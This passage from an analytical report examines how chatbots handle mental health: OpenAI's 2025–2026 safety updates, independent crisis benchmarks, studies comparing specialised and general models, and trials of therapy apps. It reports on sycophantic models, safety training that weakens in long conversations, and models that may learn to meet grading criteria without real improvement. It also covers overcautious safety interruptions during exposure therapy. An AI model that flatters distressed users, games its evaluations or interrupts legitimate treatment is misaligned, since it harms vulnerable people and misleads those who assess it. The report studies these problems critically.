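A company that looked only at the first row would see a tie and might release the worse chatbot. The benefit of training with hindsight also carried over slightly to other tasks. On a general test of sycophancy, the rate was 68.5% for the original Llama 3, 70.0% after training on immediate ratings and 66.7% after training with hindsight.

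Therapy is a much harder case than shopping. A customer can check whether a television has 8K resolution when it arrives, but nobody has shown that a language model can predict how a depressed person will feel in eight weeks. The researchers expect difficulty with long processes in which many causes interact.

The method is also harder to apply to therapy, because hope is part of the outcome in depression, whereas a customer's hopes have no effect on the television and can be left out of the simulation. A simulator that left out the conversation's effect on the user's state of mind would miss most of the treatment. If it included that effect, false reassurance could distort its results just as it distorts the user's judgement. Hindsight seems more promising for the practical side of therapy, such as whether the user opened the letters, rang the doctor or got on the bus.

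### What OpenAI changed from August to October 2025

OpenAI relied mainly on clinicians and written rules. On 4 August 2025 it added reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also reported that more than 90 physicians in over 30 countries had helped write the criteria for grading long conversations. Later that month, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, the parents of a California teenager who had died by suicide sued the company.

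OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that its safety training can degrade in long conversations. ChatGPT might give a hotline number when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its rules after many more messages. OpenAI also described a user who has not slept for two nights and feels invincible. ChatGPT might treat this as play and encourage it with curious questions, when it should explain that sleep deprivation is dangerous. In September, OpenAI began using slower reasoning models for some conversations that showed acute distress, according to Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025).

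The largest change came on 3 October, in an update to GPT-5. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped OpenAI prepare it by writing ideal replies, rating replies from different models or advising on the approach. The update targeted psychosis and mania, suicide and self-harm, and emotional reliance. For each area, OpenAI wrote a detailed guide to good and bad replies and used it to train the model and track its performance.

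| Area | Fall in undesired replies in live use, against August's GPT-5 | Fall according to clinicians, against GPT-4o | Replies meeting OpenAI's standard on hard tests, August and October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 52% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 42% | 50%, then 97% |

The clinicians' figures are the most informative in the table and the least favourable to OpenAI. OpenAI had said that August's GPT-5 already gave at least 25% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies. A further fall of 65% would leave at most about 26% of GPT-4o's rate (0.75 × 0.35), a total reduction of at least 74%, but clinicians reported a reduction of only 39%. They judged especially difficult conversations, so the figures are not strictly comparable. However, the same guides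 shaped both the training and the automated grading, and a model can learn to meet a guide's criteria without improving as much in a psychiatrist's judgment.

Even the clinicians' count shows an improvement. The starting score for psychosis and mania was very low, but according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and the test for psychosis and mania did not exist when it released the August version.

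### How many users showed signs of a crisis

Alongside its October update, OpenAI published its first estimates of how many users may be in serious trouble. In a given week, about 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries put weekly users at 800 million, so those shares come to about 560,000, 1.2 million and 1.2 million people, with some people in more than one group.

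These estimates come from software that reads messages, not from diagnoses of the users. OpenAI warns that small changes in method can shift the numbers considerably, because the conversations are so rare that even an accurate detector produces many false alarms. The software will also miss people who hide their symptoms. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company may be understating the risk, since studies suggest that 5% to 15% of the population could be prone to delusional thinking. That range estimates how many people might be vulnerable, so it doesn't contradict the 0.07% who showed signs of an emergency in one week, and neither figure measures how many people ChatGPT made worse.

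### What the laboratories have done since

In November 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), the model did slightly worse than the October version on the tests for mental health and emotional reliance, but still better than the August one.

OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) announced tests that simulate extended conversations about mental health. In May, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) introduced "safety summaries", short factual notes that carry warning signs from one chat to a later one for a limited time. Safe replies in simulated suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39% across separate conversations. Also in May, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026)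 announced an optional feature: the company may alert a friend or relative the user has chosen.

The August 2026 update scored worse than its predecessor on one measure. In a deliberately hard test reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), software playing difficult users held long conversations with each model, and graders counted the share of the model's messages that complied with policy. On self-harm, the share fell from 96.7% for the previous model to 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the new version for Plus and Pro subscribers, so the rate of violations tripled. OpenAI saw no such increase in trials with real users, released the model, and promised to investigate the discrepancy.

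That decision fits poorly with the lesson OpenAI said it had learned from the flattering update of April 2025, that poor behaviour should block a release even when A/B tests look good. When it released GPT-5.1, the company also explained that A/B tests give only a rough early signal, because the tests are small and dangerous replies are rare. However, GPT-5.6 Sol still did better on self-harm than the model OpenAI offered in May, which scored 85.2%. In September, OpenAI reported that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, was safer than GPT-5.6 Sol on challenging requests, including some where the danger came from the context rather than the request itself. That result covers all kinds of harmful requests, not only those about self-harm.

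In 2026, Google described its work on Gemini, which included training it not to reinforce false beliefs. This work has similar aims to OpenAI's October update. Anthropic and OpenAI gave the research organisation Transluce anonymised information about how people use Claude and ChatGPT for mental health support, so that it could make an outside test more realistic.

### Outside tests

Independent testers broadly confirm that newer models handle an obvious crisis better. Transluce simulated more than 50,000 conversations between users in crisis and 77 model versions released from May 2024 to July 2026. It found large improvements in these obvious cases, but continuing problems in less clear ones, such as when a user asks for a story or roleplay about suicide.

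Earlier checks of GPT-5 had produced similar results. In October 2025, psychiatrists at Stanford, working with Common Sense Media, found that it detected mental health problems better than GPT-4o and gave more specific advice, but could not detect harmful patterns over a long conversation. The MIT laboratory that had worked with OpenAI on its study of heavy use also found a significant improvement, except when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. This exception matters because training a model for approval would be expected to make it worse at handling dependence.

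Every company's models still struggle with subtle distress. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that the company Mpathic tested six models on 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long and designed by a team of 50 licensed clinicians. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score. GeekWire reported that GPT-5.2 was best at avoiding harm but not always proactive enough, and that Gemini 2.5 Flash was weaker on early warning signs. All the models did worst on eating disorders, where a user may present the illness as discipline or healthy eating.

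*35% of AI Chatbots Fail Mental Crisis Interventions* (Voss, 2026) reports that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google recognised distress but gave no crisis resource in 35% of test conversations on Scale AI's DistressBench. This failure was most common in longer conversations, where the models offered sympathy instead. A year earlier, OpenAI had reported more than 95% reliability in its own tests of long conversations, which suggests that scores depend heavily on who writes the test and what counts as a failure.

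The same gap appears with teenagers. In OpenAI's August tests under its rules for under-18s, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 98.7% on self-harm and 80.8% on eating disorders. In October, Common Sense Media called ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk and found that it failed in five key areas (Bonifacic, 2026, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*).

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, by Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, tested ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations that were not limited to emergencies. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of evaluations but avoided the undesirable one in only 53.1%. They commonly did well at emotional support but poorly at supporting users' own learning and agency. This combination is unfortunate for someone with anxiety, since recovery depends largely on learning to manage without the helper.

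### The commercial cost

Some users disliked how cold the safer GPT-5 was, which was a problem for a company that wanted more daily users. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that some of them tried to rebuild GPT-4o on their own computers when OpenAI retired it in February 2026. They complained that GPT-5.2's guardrails discouraged the kind of relationship they had formed with the older model. One psychologist compared the loss to the end of a close friendship.

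OpenAI said 0.1% of its users, or perhaps 100,000 people, still used GPT-4o every day. That is too few to threaten the business, but the figure includes only people who kept choosing an old model, which by then required a subscription. People who found GPT-5 a little dull and opened ChatGPT less often would be far more numerous and would never write a protest, but OpenAI hasn't published how many there were.

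Some safeguards do not lower user approval. When OpenAI compared ordinary conversations with and without safety summaries, users showed no meaningful preference. Almost all users will never notice a measure that operates only in rare, dangerous conversations. Approval falls when the chatbot's everyday manner changes, such as when it praises users less or is less eager to agree. GPT-5.1's slight decline on the emotional reliance test is consistent with this, although the model also differed from its predecessor in other ways.

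### Are general assistants becoming more like purpose-built tools?

OpenAI has used methods similar to those behind purpose-built mental health tools. Clinicians wrote ideal replies for OpenAI, much as experts wrote dialogues for Therabot, and the clinicians' ratings resemble the annotations Slingshot used for Ash.

General-purpose chatbots and purpose-built mental health tools still have different aims. OpenAI's October update concerned conversations that involve a fraction of one percent of users in a week. A woman with moderate depression who asks ChatGPT every evening whether her colleagues hate her may never trigger these safeguards. In OpenAI's own example of a good response, a user believes that aircraft are stealing his thoughts, and ChatGPT gently tells him that this can't happen, offers a breathing exercise, suggests a doctor or the 988 line, and invites him to keep talking. This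 is a reasonable immediate response, but a course of CBT would also include something for him to practise over the following week and a discussion of how it went.

OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presented an open test, developed with more than 80 licensed mental health experts, that covers everyday stress and difficult relationships as well as emergencies. But the test scores a model's replies, so a model could do very well on it without any user's depression improving.

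Purpose-built tools have less of an advantage in training for wellbeing than their marketing implies. Neither Therabot's makers nor Slingshot has described training a model directly to lower users' PHQ-9 scores. The tools' stronger advantage is that a company with one purpose can measure symptoms and choose the version that reduces them most, even if that version annoys people. OpenAI would have to make the same choice for a product that more than a billion people use, most of them for purposes other than mental health.

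## Does specialisation improve the therapeutic conversation?

Researchers have reached conflicting results on whether chatbots trained or instructed for therapy talk more like therapists than ChatGPT does. The results conflict partly because the studies compare very different products and partly because psychologists disagree about what a good reply is.

### What therapists do that general assistants don't

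Scholich, Barr and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, gave the same two scripts to 17 licensed therapists and seven chatbots. In one script, a user is caught between a girlfriend and disapproving parents. In the other, a user describes depression and social anxiety, and later suicidal thoughts. The five or six messages in each script stayed the same whatever the therapist or chatbot replied.

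The researchers used the versions of the chatbots available on 1 May 2024. Three were general assistants (GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3 Sonnet) and four were companion or character apps (Replika, Pi, Character.ai and Chai). Two raters then counted the therapeutic techniques in the replies.

| Average per participant or chatbot | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
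| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Explanations of psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmations of something the user did or said | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassurances | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Words written | 393 | 1,415 |

Therapists asked for more detail about twice for every suggestion they made, while chatbots made roughly two suggestions for every request for detail. The chatbots gave more advice overall because they wrote 3.6 times as much, but they made nearly a third fewer suggestions per word than the therapists. Adjusting for length widens the gap in requests for detail, which therapists made about once every 60 words and chatbots about once every 420.

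The therapists also read the conversations with ChatGPT, Pi and Replika, without knowing which chatbot was which. They liked the empathy and validation but were bothered by how soon the chatbots gave advice. After hearing only the user's side, Pi told him that his girlfriend's anger was unfortunate and that he deserved someone who respected him. Replika's suggestions for persuading the parents might fail in a family where nobody argues with the father. One therapist said that this directness was typical of a trainee who badly wants to help. Another explained that people are more likely to believe a conclusion they have reached themselves.

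The scripts were fixed, so when a therapist asked how long the couple had been together, the next message didn't answer. The counts therefore cannot show that the extra questions were useful. None of the seven chatbots was a purpose-built tool, and their makers have since replaced the models. Still, the study gives specialised products a clear target, which is to ask more questions and give advice later.

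### Sword Health's comparison

The most favourable evidence for specialisation comes from Sword Health, a company that sells specialised tools. *Beyond Prompting* (2026) is its sales paper for people who choose health services for employers and insurers. It reports that licensed clinical psychologists reviewed 360 conversations with two chatbots over four weeks. One chatbot ran on Sword's own mental health model and the other on a leading general-purpose model with full clinical safety instructions. The conversations contained about 6,000 turns in total, an average of about 17 each.

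Sword's headline figure is 67%, but the company words it in two ways. It says that psychologists preferred its model "67% more often", and elsewhere gives 67% as the "preference rate". The two are different results. If there were no ties and p is the share of choices that went to Sword, the first wording means

p / (1 − p) = 1.67, so p ≈ 0.63

or about 63 choices in 100 for Sword and 37 for its rival. The second wording means 67 against 33, which would be twice as often. On either reading, the figure measures which chatbot the psychologists liked better. It does not measure how much better they thought it was, and a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

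The result is unlikely to be due to chance. If the conversations formed 180 pairs, the margin of error on the lower figure would be about 7 percentage points, which leaves it well above half. The design of the comparison is a greater concern, because Sword chose the other system, which it does not name, and wrote the protocol the psychologists followed. Sword also doesn't say in its summary whether the psychologists knew which conversations came from its model.

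The company also concludes that no amount of prompting can override a model's original training. A test against one model with one set of instructions can't establish that, because the model might have won with a better prompt. Still, the comparison's strengths are that human experts read whole conversations and that the general model had instructions for the job, as it would in many commercial mental health apps.

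### MindEval

Sword has been more open about its benchmark, *MindEval*, which Pombal, D'Eon and colleagues (2025) built with clinical psychologists. One language model plays a patient, the model under test plays the clinician, and a third judges the whole conversation. The judge gives scores from 1 to 6 for clinical accuracy, ethical conduct, understanding of the patient, the therapeutic relationship, and faults typical of AI, such as stock phrases and long-winded explanations.

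Much of the work went into simulating the patients. Pombal reports in *Inside MindEval* that when given only a list of traits, the patient model produced caricatures, such as a widow who always spoke in elegies. The team therefore gave each patient a four-paragraph life story and let them disagree or change the subject. The simulated patients still open up and accept suggestions more readily than most real ones.

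Twelve general models each held 20-turn conversations with 50 of these patients. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with an average score of 3.83. Among the other best-known models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet averaged 3.68 and GPT-5 averaged 3.60. Every model scored worst on the faults typical of AI, where the top score was 3.11. Limiting the models to four sentences per turn raised average scores, which fits the brevity of Scholich's therapists. Scores fell when conversations lasted 40 turns or patients had severe symptoms. One psychologist complained that a model had "kept patients in their comfort zone" and so reinforced avoidance.

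General models have plenty of room to improve on this test, but the results can't show that specialisation brings improvement, because Sword's own model is not among the twelve. No human therapist took the test either. Because the scoring guide reserves 5 and 6 for rare, exceptional work, an ordinary therapist might not score far above 3.83.

To check the AI judge, four psychologists rated 60 conversations. The researchers measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which compares how two raters order every possible pair of conversations. If the raters agree on a share p of the pairs and there are no ties, then

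τ = 2p − 1

so τ is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Between individual psychologists, τ ranged from 0.12 to 0.39, which means they agreed on roughly 56% to 69% of pairs. Between the AI judge and the psychologists' average it was 0.38. The AI judge is therefore about as good a guide to a psychologist's opinion as another psychologist is, but that is a low bar. Averaging over 50 patients removes much of the random disagreement, though it would leave any consistent bias, such as a judge's liking for models from its own family. Pombal recommends using judges from several companies for this reason.

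### What therapist instructions add

In *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression*, Kuhlmeier, Hanschmann and colleagues (2026) tested the cheaper way to specialise a chatbot by giving GPT-4o a detailed system prompt for behavioural activation. This therapy treats depression by helping people plan activities that are likely to lift their mood. The prompt divided a session into seven phases, gave examples of good and bad dialogue for each, and limited messages to 30 words.

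Ten licensed or trainee psychotherapists rated 48 sessions with simulated users. The chatbot completed all seven phases in every session and scored 3.94 overall on a scale from 0 to 6. It scored highest for assessing mood (5.42) and planning activities (4.98), and lowest for explaining how rewards help people keep up an activity (2.92). The raters mainly criticised its clinical reasoning, because it didn't sufficiently question whether a plan suited the person or would work. For example, if a depressed student agreed to run five miles tomorrow, a good therapist would ask whether a walk to the shop was more realistic.

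The simulated users were easy to work with, averaging 1.23 out of 6 for difficulty. The researchers also didn't test GPT-4o without the long prompt, so it is unclear how much the instructions improved it. The results do show that a prompt can make a general model follow a procedure, but it is harder to write a prompt that makes the model judge when the procedure doesn't fit the patient.

Steenstra and colleagues made the missing comparison between chatbots with and without specialised instructions. They paired each chatbot with simulated patients who had alcohol problems, for up to four weekly sessions. After each session, a language model described the patient's week, including any relapse, worsening shame or other setback. One version of ChatGPT, running GPT-5, had almost no instructions, while another ran the same model with a detailed prompt for motivational interviewing, a method that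 draws out a person's own reasons for change. They also tested Gemini 2.5 Flash with that prompt and the popular "Psychologist" character on Character.AI.

Plain ChatGPT had the fewest adverse outcomes, with 217 across 30 simulated courses of treatment. Gemini with the therapist prompt had 262, the Character.AI psychologist had 268, and ChatGPT with the therapist prompt had 362, two-thirds more than without it. Patients' recovery scores improved significantly only with plain ChatGPT and prompted Gemini. However, three of plain ChatGPT's simulated patients died by suicide, compared with one for each prompted model, although these numbers are too small to distinguish from chance.

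The researchers suggest that "therapist mode" may have caused friction. This is plausible, because a chatbot that keeps returning to someone's drinking is harder to talk to than one that just chats. Results also varied by model, with Gemini doing much better than ChatGPT on the same prompt. However, the researchers did not test Gemini without the prompt, so it is unclear whether the prompt helped or harmed its performance.

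Simulated patients who "read" a US government booklet on drinking had 489 adverse outcomes, more than with any of these chatbots. A standard booklet probably doesn't do so much more harm than a chatbot to real drinkers. More likely, the simulated patients got worse by default unless something replied to them, which should make readers cautious about all the other results. Nine reviewers with knowledge of treating addiction rated the patients' realism at 3.77 out of 5, which is good for a simulation but leaves room for this sort of error.

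### Small specialised models and older therapy apps

Fine-tuning on therapy conversations doesn't guarantee a better chatbot either. *Reasoning Over Recall* (Al Kafi, Moni and Banshal, 2026) compared two small general models, Qwen2.5-3B and Phi-3-Mini, with two larger models that other developers had fine-tuned for mental health. For each of 50 messages, software supplied the models with excerpts from similar counselling conversations, and each model wrote one reply. An AI judge scored the replies for empathy from 1 to 5.

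The general models averaged 3.72 and 3.50, and the specialised ones 3.26 and 3.24. The specialised models tended to ignore the excerpts and give stock advice, such as breathing exercises, instead. The researchers warn that narrow fine-tuning can damage a model's general reasoning, including its ability to follow what the user has just said. Phi-3-Mini failed the safety check on 4% of messages, while the other three models passed on every message.

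The comparison was uneven because both specialised models were built on Meta's much older Llama 2, and a newer general model might have beaten them at almost any task. The model used as the judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, was also closely related to the winner. The researchers report that human raters confirmed the ranking, but there were only three raters, all of them students. The result is a useful warning about cheap fine-tuning, but it gives little evidence about what a company could achieve by specialising a strong current model.

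Older evidence supports the same conclusion. In 2024, Rządeczka and colleagues tested how well chatbots corrected cognitive biases, which are habitual errors in how people judge themselves and others. General models did better than dedicated therapy chatbots on 67% of the dimensions tested, as Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful*. This was a fair criticism of the therapy apps of the time, but both kinds of product have since changed their models, so the result no longer describes them. The study also did not show that the apps harmed anyone.

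### When safety habits interrupt treatment

Suhas and colleagues' main claim is that a model trained to soothe people may interrupt treatments that involve deliberate discomfort. This is a stronger argument for specialisation than empathy scores are.

Prolonged exposure, a treatment for post-traumatic stress disorder, is one of these. The patient retells a frightening memory in detail to learn that the distress is survivable. A patient describing a car crash may shake or struggle to speak, and the therapist then tries to keep her with the memory, perhaps by asking her to rate her distress. Telling her to feel the floor under her feet and remember that she is safe would usually be kind, but during the exercise it stops her from learning that she can survive the distress, and repeats the avoidance that keeps the fear going.

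Suhas and colleagues gave four general-purpose models 250 moments from synthetic exposure therapy sessions, and three AI judges scored the replies. In a car crash scene, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite asked the client to notice her feet on the floor and mentioned a crisis line. When another client recalled being held hostage, it told him to follow the instructions of the authorities on the scene, as if the siege were still happening.

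Most of the scenes (175) showed a client in serious distress but not in immediate danger. The models nearly always acknowledged the distress in these scenes, scoring between 0.90 and 1.00 out of 1. Their scores for therapeutic appropriateness varied much more: 0.90 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.62 for Gemini, 0.61 for Qwen 3.5 and 0.48 for GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI. A test that measured only warmth would have missed the lower scores for appropriateness. The paper places more emphasis on a sharp drop in scores at the highest level of risk, but that level had only six scenes, and the paper gives two different scores for Sonnet there, 0.72 and 0.33.

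The researchers blame safety training, which rewards models for comforting people and pointing them to help. That probably explains part of the pattern, but they tested no model without such training. Safety training also can't explain all of it, because the judges flagged Sonnet only twice for inserting crisis resources, compared with 139 times for Gemini.

In a second experiment, the models helped clients challenge unhelpful thoughts, a standard CBT exercise, and all scored at least 0.93. The researchers then added language about severe distress, such as thoughts of self-harm, to 29 everyday exercises. Sonnet usually finished the exercise but often added a safety check, and its score fell to 0.84. Qwen and Gemini, which had often interrupted exposure, stayed at 0.95. The researchers describe the failures in the two therapies as the same pattern, but the best model in one therapy ranked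 only third in the other. Many clinicians would also want a therapist to ask about self-harm when a client mentions it, whatever the exercise.

Interrupting may be the right default for a general assistant, because someone who retells an assault to ChatGPT alone at night has no therapist to help if the memory becomes overwhelming. But it is a fault in a product that offers exposure therapy, and a company that builds such a product on a general model gets the same behaviour. Sword Health makes a related complaint that general safety filters treat a past suicide attempt like a present intention. It has released its own filters, called MindGuard, to tell the two apart.

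### Where the general models of 2026 stand

Any specialised product also has to compete with general-purpose models that keep changing. For *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) had three clinicians pick out the 610 conversations about mental health from OpenAI's HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. Twenty general models each wrote one reply to every conversation. Three AI judges marked the replies, and each model's score is roughly the share of available points it earned.

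| Model | Share of points earned |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 63% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 62% |
| Grok 4.5 | 61% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18% |

The first five are statistically tied. They score more than three times as high as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early ChatGPT model, so studies of chatbots from that generation reveal little about the ones people use now. On the 119 hardest conversations, the best model scored only about 42%.

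Newer models have not always scored higher than their predecessors. GPT-5.6 Sol scored slightly below GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 below Claude Opus 5, and Kimi K3 below Kimi K2.6. The difference between the OpenAI models is small enough to be doubtful, but the other two are clear. Each newer model does better on general benchmarks, so gains in areas such as coding don't automatically carry over to mental health.

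HealthBench-Psych provides little evidence about therapy itself. The largest group of conversations concerned mental health around pregnancy and birth, and many others were about medication or sleep, where a single well-informed answer may be what the user needs. A model can score well on such questions and still give advice too early to someone whose relationship is failing. The test also included no purpose-built tools, so it shows how well general-purpose models perform but not whether specialised ones do better.

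### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Models tested | Judge | Length of conversation | Who ran or paid for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholich and colleagues | Three general assistants and four companion or character apps of May 2024, against therapists | Two researchers counted techniques; 17 therapists commented | Five or six user messages per script | Stanford and Palo Alto universities |
| Sword Health | Sword's own model and an unnamed general model with clinical instructions | Licensed clinical psychologists | About 17 turns | Sword Health |
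| Pombal and colleagues | 12 general models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | AI, checked against four psychologists | 20 turns, or 40 in one test | Sword Health |
| Kuhlmeier and colleagues | GPT-4o with a detailed treatment prompt | Ten psychotherapists or trainees | One complete session | German universities |
| Steenstra and colleagues | GPT-5 with and without a therapist prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash with it, Character.AI | AI | Up to four sessions of 96 messages | Northeastern University and Harvard Medical School |
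| Al Kafi and colleagues | Two small general models and two Llama 2 models fine-tuned for mental health | AI, checked by three students | One reply | Universities in Bangladesh and India |
| Suhas and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Qwen 3.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, GPT-OSS-20B | Three AI models | One reply | Penn State, Emory and Georgia Tech |
| Flathers and colleagues | 20 general models, up to Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Three AI models | One reply | Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, with no external funding |

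Much of the conflict comes from different meanings of "specialised". For Sword it means a model trained for mental health, for Steenstra a model given a page of instructions, and for Al Kafi a small, outdated model with extra training. Sword's and Steenstra's results are compatible. Sword argues that instructions are a poor substitute for training. Steenstra's finding that a therapist prompt made ChatGPT worse independently supports the claim that instructions work poorly, but the evidence that training works better comes mainly from Sword's own comparison.

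The length of the test conversation matters because some faults show only over time. Reassurance may be right at first, but by the twentieth reply it may be keeping someone from facing a problem. Single-reply tests can't detect this, and they favour whichever model fits the most good content into one answer, which is close to what the therapists in Scholich's study disliked. Longer tests can detect it, but most use simulated patients, who are too agreeable.

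Judges can score the same replies differently. In the exposure study, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the replies an average of 0.52 for therapeutic appropriateness and GPT-5.4 gave them 0.90, because Opus judged them by the standards of therapy and GPT-5.4 by those of ordinary support. Human experts also disagree. Myers reports in *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* that clinicians work from three incompatible frameworks, one that puts safety first, one centred on keeping the person engaged, and one informed by culture. A clinician who puts safety first might praise the mention of a crisis line in the middle of an exercise, while one focused on engagement might see it as the moment the client stopped talking. The Stanford researchers advise developers to keep such disagreements visible instead of averaging them.

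It is harder to assess whether spending money on training a specialist model helps, because the only clear result in favour of one comes from its maker, and the academic teams did not test that model. A fairer test would compare three versions of one strong model: as released, with the best instructions clinicians can write, and after training for therapy. Psychologists who didn't know which version was which would then read long conversations with real people. None of these eight studies used this design.

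## Do purpose-built tools relieve symptoms better than no chatbot?

People who use a purpose-built tool for a few weeks usually report less depression than people still waiting for one. The best evidence for a generative tool comes from a trial of Therabot. Several trials that gave the comparison group something else to use, such as a workbook, found that the tool had no advantage in relieving symptoms.

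### The Therabot trial

The Dartmouth team that built Therabot recruited 210 adults with marked symptoms of depression or generalised anxiety, or a high risk of an eating disorder. Many had more than one of these problems. The researchers randomly assigned 106 people to the chatbot and 104 to a waiting list. For four weeks, the app prompted its users every day to talk to it. For the next four, they could keep using it without prompts. Only seven people withdrew, according to *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an appraisal of the trial on The Mental Elf, a mental health research blog.

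| Problem and scale | After 4 weeks | After 8 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9), average fall | 6.13 points with Therabot, 2.63 on the waiting list | 7.93 points with Therabot, 4.22 on the waiting list |
| Generalised anxiety (GAD-Q-IV), effect size | d = 0.84 (95% interval 0.38 to 1.30) | d = 0.79 (0.32 to 1.26) |
| Weight concerns (0 to 100), effect size | d = 0.82 (0.26 to 1.37) | d = 0.63 (0.07 to 1.18) |

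After four weeks, depression scores had fallen 3.5 points more among Therabot's users than among people on the waiting list, and after eight weeks, 3.7 points more. Dividing these differences by the standard deviation of the changes, about 6 points, gives a d of roughly 0.6 both times, though the other effect sizes in the table may have been calculated differently. Clinicians generally consider a 5-point fall meaningful to a patient. Therabot's users improved by more than that on average, but by week eight people on the waiting list had come close to it without a chatbot, so more than half of the users' improvement would probably have happened anyway.

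The intervals for weight concerns are wide. By week eight the true effect could have been anything from negligible to very large.

Users sent an average of 260 messages on 24 different days, but individual totals ranged from 1 to 1,557 messages. They rated their working alliance with Therabot about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a human therapist. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. The 106 users sent about 27,600 messages in total, so staff intervened about once per thousand messages. That rate is low, but a team read the messages during the trial, and an app without that team might do worse.

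About 27% of participants were already receiving some other treatment, but this is a minor concern because random assignment should have spread them fairly evenly across the groups. The self-selected sample is a larger concern. About 60% of participants had a degree, and the researchers acknowledge that the trial may have attracted younger people who were comfortable with technology and open to AI. People who distrust chatbots might benefit much less.

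### What a waiting list can and cannot show

A waiting-list control group accounts for the recovery that would have happened without the tool. It also accounts for any effect of filling in the PHQ-9 every few weeks, which might prompt people to look after themselves, because both groups do it.

The 3.5 points still include the effects of everything else that came with Therabot. If two women have the same symptoms, one might get a message every morning asking how she is, a patient chatbot to talk to at night, the hope that comes with starting treatment, and some CBT exercises. The other is told she can start next month. If the first woman improves more, the exercises may be the reason, but so may the attention, the hope or a pleasant conversation. The trial therefore supports the claim that Therabot helps, but we can't tell from it whether the expert-written dialogues that make Therabot different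 from ChatGPT are the reason.

A waiting list can also enlarge the gap in two ways. People who expect treatment soon may put off other steps, such as calling a doctor or taking up running, and so may do worse than if they had never heard of the study. Participants also cannot be kept from knowing whether they have the chatbot when they rate their own symptoms, and a user who has grown fond of it may rate them as slightly milder. The Dartmouth team tried to give both groups similar amounts of contact with staff, which reduces bias from differences in attention but not bias in the self-ratings.

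A trial of Wysa used an ordinary waiting list of patients whom a London NHS trust had not yet been able to treat. *Real-World Testing of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Agent as an Early Intervention* reports that depression scores changed by an average of 2.62 points over 12 weeks with Wysa and 2.59 without it. The researchers screened 2,161 patients but randomised only 76, and lost touch with 30 of those. If the losses were similar in both groups, the margin of error on the difference is about 3 points either way, so Wysa may have helped a fair amount or not at all. The more useful finding may be that 99 of the 625 patients invited agreed to take part.

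### When the comparison group also gets something

Limbic tested its generative app, Limbic Care, on about 540 members of the public whose depression or anxiety symptoms were above a clinical threshold. Unlike the comparison group in Therabot's trial, which was put on a waiting list, Limbic's comparison group got a digital workbook, a website with text and pictures that taught CBT material on low mood, worry or sleep. The app covered the same problems through conversation and tailored the exercises to what the user told it.

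According to *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, app users opened the material 2.4 times as often as workbook users and spent 3.8 times as long on it. After six weeks, both groups' symptoms had fallen by comparable amounts, so the app users' greater engagement did not come with greater symptom relief.

The CBT material may have helped both groups, with the conversation adding little, or both groups may have been recovering anyway. The trial had no third group that got nothing, so it can't show which explanation is right. People who chose the app's guided therapy sessions improved more, but someone with the energy to start a session may already have been recovering. The researchers treat this finding as an idea for another study.

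A trial compared 12 weeks of a conversational AI platform with 12 weeks of face-to-face group therapy and with a waiting list, in university students in psychological distress. Anxiety was lower at 12 weeks with the AI than with group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). This is stronger evidence than better results than a waiting list, because group therapy also provides attention, hope and someone to talk to. Psychiatric News' *Conversational AI May Help Reduce Anxiety in Young Adults* reported that the benefit did not extend to symptoms of post-traumatic stress. The investigators see the platform mainly as an early step or an addition to other care.

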